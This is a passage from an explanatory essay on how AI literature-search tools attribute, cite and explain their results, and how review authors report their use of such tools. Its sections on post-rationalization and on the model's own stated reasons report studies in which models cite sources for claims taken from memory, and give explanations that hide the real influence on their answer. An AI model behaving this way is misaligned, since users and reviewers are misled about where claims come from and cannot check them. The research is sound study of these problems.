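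| Source removed | Probability of the sentence | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – |
| Paper 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Paper 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Paper 3 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Paper 2 clearly mattered most. Real sentences are longer and may have a probability of one in a million, so researchers usually compare logarithms. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of a source as

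score = log p(answer with all sources) − log p(answer without that source)

Removing one source at a time can give misleading scores when two sources contain the same finding. Suppose paper 1 is the preprint of paper 2. Removing either one leaves the model with the other, so the probability of the sentence falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. Removing both lowers it to 0.20. Both papers would therefore score close to zero, although the sentence depends on the finding they share. Scientific findings often appear in an abstract, a results section, a table and several later reviews, so this problem would be common in a literature tool.

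ContextCite deals with it by removing sources in random combinations:

1. Include or leave out each source at random, many times over. The sources are usually single sentences.
2. Each time, calculate the probability p that the model would write the same statement.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but this number can take any value, so it is easier to fit with a simple formula.
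4. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v is 1 if a source was present and 0 if not. A penalty pushes most of the weights w to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.
5. Use each weight as the score of its source.

Some of the random combinations leave out both the preprint and the published paper. Without the penalty, the two papers in the example would each get a weight of about 1.39, half of the total effect of 2.77. In tests on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 random combinations were enough to match or beat the other methods they tried. In one case, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

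Shapley values, which come from game theory, assign credit more systematically by averaging each source's contribution over every possible order of adding the sources. But 20 sources have more than a million combinations, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also points out that the method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when a tool has fetched them all for the same question.

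Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much repeated facts matter in long documents with charts and tables. For about a fifth of their test questions, a necessary fact also appeared outside the evidence marked by the dataset's makers. They tested four models on such questions, using only those each model had already answered correctly. When they hid only the marked evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers were still correct. When they hid every copy they had found, this fell to between 20% and 53%. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large for all four.

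Even removing every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact. No combination of removals can show which copy the model used, and ContextCite divided the credit among them. This is harmless for many purposes, but if one paper is a trial and the other is a review that repeats its result, the pharmacologist should cite the trial and will have to identify it herself.

### Citations that support a claim the model already had

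*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful only if the source was also among the retrieved documents and influenced the statement. A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as a faithful one.

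A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to check a fact. The pharmacologist can open the paper and see that the drug impaired recall. Faithfulness matters more if the evidence changes. Suppose a journal retracts the paper, and she runs the search again without it. If the model had drawn the statement from that paper during the search, the statement might now disappear. If the statement had come from the model's training, perhaps because the paper was in its training data, it might come back with a new citation that makes it look independently confirmed.

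To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues planted short phrases from an answer in documents the model had not cited for that point, then asked the question again. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% applies only to documents the researchers had altered, though it is sometimes misread as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

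Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model and added a control without planted text. The planted words drew the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. In one variant, the text was planted in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% in the control, so the planted text does not account for the high rate.

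They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the base model, though the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

Planting text in a source is an indirect test of whether citations are faithful. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. A few matching words can therefore lead the model to cite a source, but this doesn't prove that the first citation was unfaithful. A hurried human reader might also have taken the altered summary as support.

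Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the cause more directly. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value was using the passages, while one that still gave the original was using its memory. Among six open models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. Among the five models from one family, this share generally rose with model size. The four larger models in the study included citations in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their other answers.

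These rates depend on the design of the test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rate because a model could read the true date in a heading. The size of the change also mattered. One model kept the original date in 5% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16% when it was more than a century off. A model may reject an absurd date but rely on the passage when the date is plausible. The largest model often gave the false date with a warning that the source seemed wrong, which a scientist would probably prefer to the same answer without a warning.

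Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect answers from memory without having to edit the passages and ask the model again. They measured how often each method scored an answer from memory higher than one from the passages, where guessing would give 50%. ContextCite reached 51% on the one model they tried it on. The model still has the answer in memory when the passages are removed, so removing them may change little, whichever source it used. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the date itself with and without the passages, and averaged 79%. Even so, at least 55% of the warnings would have been false alarms.

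In an experiment by Abbas and colleagues, software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing. They argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with that memory. Their argument is convincing for ordinary use, when the passage and the memory match. In the experiment, however, the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good checker should have caught many of the mismatches. The software seems to have failed because it handles dates poorly.

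Looking inside the model may eventually work better. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports that intervening in a model's internal workings corrected citation failures, for example by making it add a missing citation. According to Abbas and colleagues, research of this kind on one small model found that it used simple shortcuts to choose citations and a separate process to produce the answer. If larger models work the same way, training them to answer questions better may not improve their citations.

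### Reasons in the model's own words

Some tools also explain their choices in prose. Scholar Labs adds a note to each paper about how the paper answers the user's question. A user could also ask a chatbot why it left out a particular paper and get a sensible reply. But a language model generates that reply the same way it generates any other text, so the reply may not match the calculation that excluded the paper.

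In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Wallat and colleagues based their citation test on a similar strategy. They also cite research showing that models rely heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks but add it afterwards in others.

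According to Khan and Bhuyan, the 2025 study VERITAS found that the written reasoning of two AI search agents did not always match the searches they ran, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. They add that this is a separate problem from unfaithful citations. For example, an agent might describe its search accurately but still cite the wrong passage.

There is less evidence on stated reasons than on citations, and neither of these experiments involved a literature tool. But developers could test a literature tool in much the same way. If it gives a trial's sample of only 12 patients as the reason for a low ranking, they could change the number in the abstract to 1,200 and run the ranking again. If the trial's rank doesn't change, the small sample was probably not the reason.

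### Tracing a sentence to training text

If a sentence in an AI-written answer did not come from a retrieved paper, it must come from what the model learned in training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Ai2 that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text for passages that match a model's output exactly. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it. Each step in looking up a phrase halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 steps are enough for four trillion entries. The tool then uses BM25 to rank the documents it finds.

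A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model may have learned them from a different document, since the same phrase may occur in hundreds of others. OLMoTrace can also miss the true source if the model changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on very short snippets, but much worse on those longer than 15 tokens, because every changed name interrupted the match. A paraphrased sentence from a medical paper would probably cause the same problem.

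The method also requires the training data, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish. OLMoTrace could not have traced the statements that Scholar QA labelled "LLM Memory", because a closed model wrote them. ContextCite needs the probabilities that a model gives to each word, and Abbas and colleagues say that closed frontier models don't provide the probabilities their own method needs.

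### What literature tools offer

The explanations available to users are much simpler. The clearest are the Boolean queries that tools such as Web of Science Research Assistant display. Scopus AI also displayed a query when Tay tested it, but the query doesn't explain why the tool retrieved other papers using embeddings. PubMed finds papers by keyword and then reorders the top 500 with a machine-learning model, so the order is harder to explain than the selection.

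Tay understood that Elicit used SPLADE, which scores every matching word, but the interface did not show users those scores. Displaying them should need no new research, although a later ranking stage might still change the order of the results.

None of the five tools compared earlier appears to show users named features or scores calculated by removing sources. O'Neill and colleagues published a web app for exploring the features in their astronomy and computer science abstracts, but it is a research demonstration. Most users get a citation next to a sentence, sometimes with the passage the sentence supposedly came from. The citation helps them check whether the source supports the sentence, but doesn't guarantee that the source produced it. Getting such explanations also doesn't necessarily help people understand more.

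All the methods are also limited to material the tool has processed. They can split paper B's score into parts because the tool has an embedding of paper B, and they can measure the effect of removing a source because the tool had fetched it. If a finding appears only in a table and the tool has only the abstract, no autoencoder can recover the finding from the embedding. A paper missing from the index has no embedding, features or rank to explain.

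Primo Research Assistant, for example, leaves out material from content owners who have opted out. If one of them published the largest trial of the pharmacologist's drug, she would not learn about it even from a perfect explanation of why each paper is on her list.

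## Visible search steps, source links and reporting rules

Developers can make a literature tool more open without explaining its calculations, by letting users see and change the intermediate steps of a search or by linking each statement to a source. Authors who use the tool can report what they did with it. These measures help only if people look at this information and notice something they would otherwise have missed.

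### Tools that show their steps

In *HiPaper* (November 2026), Jia, Jiang and colleagues present a tool that lets the user step in at three stages. First, it suggests extra keywords, and she accepts or rejects each one. Then it sorts the papers it finds into clusters and shows each paper's citation count, a relevance score, and machine-written summaries of the background and method. She saves the papers she wants in up to three folders (Knowledge Pockets). Finally, the tool draws a graph of how her chosen papers relate, for example where one extends another, and answers questions using only the papers she has added to the chat. When she points at a citation, she sees the evidence behind it.

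A pharmacologist with a tool like this could exclude an irrelevant paper before it affected the answer. She might also notice that none of the clusters dealt with older patients. But a language model labels the clusters in advance, and she can't see why it grouped the papers as it did. She also can't inspect papers the tool doesn't have. HiPaper holds 131,715 papers from 39 computer science journals and conferences, all from 2021 or later. It has only their abstracts, mostly because of copyright.

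Jia and colleagues tried the tool with 14 doctoral students in computing at one university. Each student worked on one familiar topic and one unfamiliar topic, in varying order. For each topic, they had up to 25 minutes to find three themes, choose two or three papers per theme, and describe how the themes were related.

The students gave the tool 74 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. On a seven-point scale, they rated its help with search and discovery at 5.4 for the unfamiliar topic and 4.8 for the familiar one. The other four ratings, including trust in the AI, showed no clear difference between the topics. The one positive result is weak evidence, because five independent comparisons with no real differences would still have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one statistically significant result.

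The logs of students' actions are more informative, although three sets were lost. Students mostly collected papers before analysing them when the topic was familiar, but alternated between searching and analysis when it wasn't. One student read the tool's analysis to learn what a concept meant, then returned to the search knowing better what to look for. People evidently act on intermediate results when they can see them, and a tool that delivers only a finished report prevents this.

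Jia and colleagues didn't test what the students had learned or judge the quality of their themes, and every student used the same tool. They argue that a fair comparison with Google Scholar or a deep research tool is difficult because the results depend so much on the user. But they could have hidden HiPaper's intermediate steps from half of the students and compared the two groups.

MedViz, the visual map from He and colleagues (January 2026), is designed to show the articles surrounding those used in an answer. The user supplies a list of articles, such as the results of a PubMed search. The software turns each one into an embedding, reduces the embedding to two coordinates, and plots the article as a point, with similar articles close together. It can display up to a million points. The user selects a region, and AI agents answer questions from the articles in it.

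This could help the pharmacologist see that an answer about memory drew on only one part of the field. However, a flat map must distort the distances between papers. If four papers are all equally different from one another, three can go at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no point on the page is that same distance from all three. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so two papers may look close together on the map when they aren't.

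The map also contains only the articles on the user's list. If her PubMed search missed paper B, the map has no dot for it, and an empty region could mean that nobody has studied a question or that her search was too narrow. He and colleagues describe uses for MedViz, such as getting to know an unfamiliar field, but the main text of their paper includes no test with users.

### When openness creates misplaced trust

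Source links are the most common transparency feature, and they can make people trust an answer more than they should. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Reference links made participants trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

A link shows that a claim can be checked, but readers may take it as a sign that somebody has checked it. Melumad found that people given AI summaries with live links seldom felt much need to open them. Readers who don't open the links won't notice if one leads nowhere.

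More trust can be reasonable, since most answers may be right. In this invented example, a tool gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Version of the tool | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Links that only reassure | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 |
| Links that people use to check | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 |

In the second version, users accept 85% of both right and wrong answers instead of 70%, so they are more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. In the third version, they accept just as many right answers but reject most of the wrong ones. A questionnaire about trust could give similar results for both versions, so an experiment has to include wrong answers and count how often people accept them.

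*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Participants relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the model explained them. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

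The two studies measured different things, and both results can be true if links help readers who open them while reassuring those who don't. The finding about contradictions is a problem for developers because a company that removes every inconsistency from its tool's prose may also remove one of the few warnings that readers notice.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with sources in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read retrieved passages and about as accurate, but they followed the model too readily when it was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than the passages alone did. Showing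 both the passages and an explanation was no better than showing only the passages.

Warnings about uncertainty have had mixed results. Li and Aral found that highlighting a model's confidence made people less willing to trust its answers, even when the confidence was high. But Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people researching cars spotted many more of an AI tool's errors when doubtful information was marked in colour. A warning seems to work best when it points to a particular figure the user can look up.

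Tools can also make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs on 199 people, including one that asked people for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a good reason not to judge HiPaper or other tools by their usability scores.

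Few of the people in these experiments were scientists, and the questions had definite answers. The experiments measured whether people accept wrong statements, which is related to knowing what the papers say. The results don't apply to missing papers, because the tool doesn't link to papers it left out. Even when someone opens a link, the passage may support the statement without being what the tool used to generate it.

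### What authors have to record

Reporting rules serve a different reader, the colleague or referee who wants to know how the authors used AI in a finished review. The most influential rules come from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews back its aims: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains what RAISE means for review authors.

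Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. They generally don't need to mention software that only corrected their grammar. Finding candidate papers isn't among the examples of such judgements, although a tool that ranks papers arguably suggests which ones matter.

Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues published *GUEST*, a newer set of 51 recommendations for software engineering, in July 2026. Some are for people who conduct reviews, some are for people who test AI tools, and many are for both. The team checked its list against RAISE and added five recommendations as a result.

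| What to report | RAISE | GUEST |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the tool | Name, version and date of use | Name, platform, version and date of use |
| Purpose | Why the authors used AI and which parts of the review it affected | Every process and task that AI supported |
| Prompts | Public where practical | How the authors developed them, the final wording and the date they last ran it |
| Settings | Any changes from the user guide | All settings and parameters |
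| Evidence that it works | Published tests, plus checks for this particular review | Comparison with at least two human researchers |
| Outputs and data | Public where practical, with the steps taken to verify them | Open access to data, analysis and results |
| Costs | No separate item | All costs, including human effort |
| Interests | The authors' interests in the tool, and who funded it | Financial and other interests of people testing tools |
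| Limitations | Each one, with its likely effect on the review | Remaining doubts about the reliability of the results |

The item on outputs could be the most useful to someone looking for paper B. If the authors publish every screening decision, a reader can find out whether the AI rejected the paper. But authors can publish only the decisions that the tool gives them.

The name of a third set of reporting rules, PRISMA-trAIce, has caused trouble. Holst and colleagues (2025) proposed the rules in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* as an extension of PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. The 14 items follow the order of a paper from title to discussion, and cover which AI tool the review team used, how people worked with it, how well it performed and what its limits were. The extension also adapts PRISMA's flow diagram, which shows how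 many papers remained after each stage.

In August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues raised concerns about the checklist in a letter, *PRISMA-trAIce: A Name Without Endorsement*, on behalf of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees the official versions. By September, Cochrane (2026) had reported that a partial update of PRISMA to cover AI tools was under way. Until the update appears, authors have to choose between several overlapping lists.

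### Numbers that hide missing papers

GUEST is particularly useful for reporting a screening tool's performance. Most papers in a screening task are irrelevant, so a tool can be highly accurate while missing most of the relevant ones. In this invented example, 300 of 10,000 papers are relevant.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers found | 120 | 285 |
| Relevant papers missed | 180 | 15 |
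| Irrelevant papers wrongly kept | 30 | 700 |
| Irrelevant papers rejected | 9,670 | 9,000 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 92.9% |
| Recall | 40% | 95% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Tool 1 is more accurate, but a review based on it would lose 180 papers. The Matthews correlation coefficient in the last row, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

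where TP and FN are the relevant papers found and missed, and FP and TN are the irrelevant papers kept and rejected. It allows for the large number of irrelevant papers, but it still prefers tool 1, because it treats a missed paper and a wrongly kept one as equally bad, although a missed one does a review more harm.

Kitchenham and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted version of the coefficient that penalises missed papers more heavily. They describe a real test on 9,695 articles in which the model that ranked best depended on the measure used. The model with the highest accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant studies, the one with the highest ordinary coefficient missed 43.9%, and the one with the highest weighted coefficient missed 5.8%. They also want authors to publish all four counts, from which anyone can calculate recall.

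These counts cover only the papers that went into screening. GUEST gives no guidance on the initial search because it treats search engines and digital libraries as outside researchers' control. This omission matters less for a review based on a Boolean search, since PRISMA already covers how to report one. It is a bigger problem when a scientist finds papers with an AI tool, because the search is then the least visible step.

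RAISE's guidance on choosing tools, which Cochrane summarised in 2026, says reviewers can use AI agents such as Elicit and Asta's paper search to get an early sense of the literature, but shouldn't use them for the formal search.

Rules about who does the work may protect understanding better than rules about disclosure. Under GUEST, reviewers should use AI only to check human work when they combine qualitative findings or assess the strength of the evidence, so they have to read the papers themselves. An author could follow every disclosure rule without reading the trials, as long as he reported how a model read them for him.

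### Whether authors comply

Authors often neglected much simpler reporting rules before language models arrived. Cochrane's handbook describes a study of 300 systematic reviews from November 2020. At least 20% did not report the years their search covered, and fewer than half mentioned a protocol or registration. Cochrane's own reviews, 3% of the sample, were more complete, which suggests that rules work better when an editor enforces them.

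There is little direct evidence on compliance with the new AI rules, most of which are about a year old or less. Even authors who are open about using AI can leave out details. In the 2026 biomedical review *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues state that they used SciSpace, ChatGPT and Claude between July and September 2026 to help find, summarise and organise literature, but that they did not systematically record the model versions. They checked every suggested reference against the original publication and did not use the AI summaries as evidence.

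Their PubMed search is easy to follow because they give the date, 18 September 2026, and put the complete search strategy in an appendix, so a reader can run it again. The table that summarises the search strategy lists PubMed, Google Scholar, reference lists and official websites, but the AI tools they also searched with appear in a separate section on preparing the manuscript. A reader can't work out from this account what the authors asked the AI tools, which papers the tools suggested, or what else they returned.

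The missing model versions may not have harmed the review, which is narrative and doesn't claim to cover everything. Disclosing that they were missing was also more candid than RAISE's critics might expect, since nobody would otherwise have known. A reader who knew exactly which model had answered would still need the prompts and the lists of papers, because the search index may have changed.

The same review recommends that people who use language models to extract data keep the source passages, prompts, model versions and settings. That would make a good record, but keeping it by hand over three months of casual searching is tedious. A tool that saved it automatically would help more than another checklist.

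Most scientists don't write systematic reviews, and neither RAISE nor GUEST applies when the pharmacologist writes the introduction to a paper about her own trial. She may have to follow her journal's policy on AI, but if she only named the tool, her readers would learn almost nothing about what it left out.

### Open indexes, open models and the objections

Even a complete record is less useful once the software behind it disappears. Open indexes and open models reduce this problem. For example, anyone can download the OpenAlex catalogue. If a review states which dated copy was searched, a reader can check whether that copy contained paper B.

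A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, researchers can keep a copy, run the same model years later, and use methods such as ContextCite on it. Kitchenham and colleagues ask people who test AI tools to include an open one as a baseline.

A commercial AI service can change while its name stays the same. Kitchenham and colleagues distinguish new models, which companies announce and number, from changes to safety filters, hidden instructions and PDF-processing software, which companies can make daily or even hourly without telling anyone. An author who records the version correctly may therefore still be unable to repeat her search a week later.

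Published weights don't guarantee identical answers either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds each small number away. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1.01. A server may group calculations differently depending on how busy it is, and a tiny difference may change the next word when two are almost equally likely. Kitchenham and colleagues cite research that attributes some of the inconsistency in models' answers to this kind of variation.

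Openness has other limits. An open index can't include full text that publishers don't allow it to share. Open weights don't reveal what data a model was trained on, and they don't make an embedding any easier to interpret. Openness may also reduce quality. OpenScholar did worse against human experts with an open model than with GPT-4o, though the open model was much smaller.

Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. According to Kitchenham and colleagues, this concern is one reason chatbots hide most of their internal reasoning. The objection is reasonable when applied to publishing a ranking formula, but much weaker when applied to giving users a record of their own searches. A list of queries and the papers they returned would help a rival very little, and it would help the pharmacologist more than the formula would.

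The objection about effort is stronger for authors than for toolmakers. Flemyng and colleagues accept that testing a tool within a review takes time, effort and skill, and that a team has to decide whether the gain is worth it. In one set of trials that Kitchenham and colleagues describe, checking a model's qualitative synthesis could take as much effort as writing it by hand. Storing a search takes far less, since all the candidates from one Scholar QA search, with their scores, would fit in a small spreadsheet.

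Human screening is also imperfect, and a single reviewer screening abstracts misses an estimated 13% of the relevant studies. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could serve as a second reviewer in rapid reviews that lack the resources for another person. If the AI only adds papers for a human to consider, its hidden workings can do little harm.

### Cochrane's trial of AI review tools

Under reporting rules, authors should show that a tool is good enough, but most can't run a large test themselves. Cochrane is trying to provide one. Its CESAR project, short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review methods, compares AI tools with human reviewers during real updates of Cochrane reviews.

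CESAR is modelled on the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. These trials compare several treatments, rather than just one, with a shared control group, drop those that do badly, and add new ones without starting again. This design suits AI tools, which may be out of date by the time an ordinary study ends. Gartlehner adds in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that testing tools in ongoing reviews should give a more realistic picture than benchmarks do.

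Cochrane received 48 submissions for its study of AI tools and chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Gartlehner, describes the study, which will cover 10 to 15 review updates and assign the AI tools at random. For each update, it will compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data.

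It measures:

- **Accuracy**, including recall and precision.
- **Stability**, by running each fully automated task ten times in one day.
- **Time** from the start of a task to a verified result.
- **Usability**, with a standard questionnaire and open questions.
- **Errors**, including whether they change a review's combined results or its rating of the evidence.

The last of these may be the most valuable. People often say that AI is acceptable as long as it doesn't affect a review's conclusions, but according to Gartlehner, nobody has measured how often it does.

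In screening, a tool is dropped if its recall is below 80% or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that finds 88 of 100 relevant papers is dropped because its interval reaches only about 93%. A tool that finds 22 of 25 also has 88% recall, but the smaller sample raises the upper end to about 96%, so the tool stays in until there is more evidence.

These thresholds come from a survey of what people expect of AI, since there is no agreed standard for "good enough". For data extraction, the minimum is 90%, and a tool also fails if more than 3% of its results contain major errors. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, human reviewers also make errors in about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews, though most are minor.

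The sample is small and Cochrane did not choose the reviews at random, so the analysis will be exploratory. Gartlehner also has a possible conflict of interest, because RTI International, one of the two institutions he works for, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He disclosed this and has no personal connection with either company.

Cochrane planned for the study to last six to eight months, with interim analyses in mid-2026 and results towards the end of the year. In October, Tahmasebi and colleagues wrote that there was still no reliable answer about how well such tools work.

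CESAR starts after the database search, so it can't show whether an AI search would have missed a trial. None of its outcomes measures what the reviewers understand. The usability questionnaire measures how easy the software is to use, and the accuracy measures apply to the finished work, whether a person or the software did it. A team could finish in half the time with every figure correct and still be less able to explain why two trials disagree.
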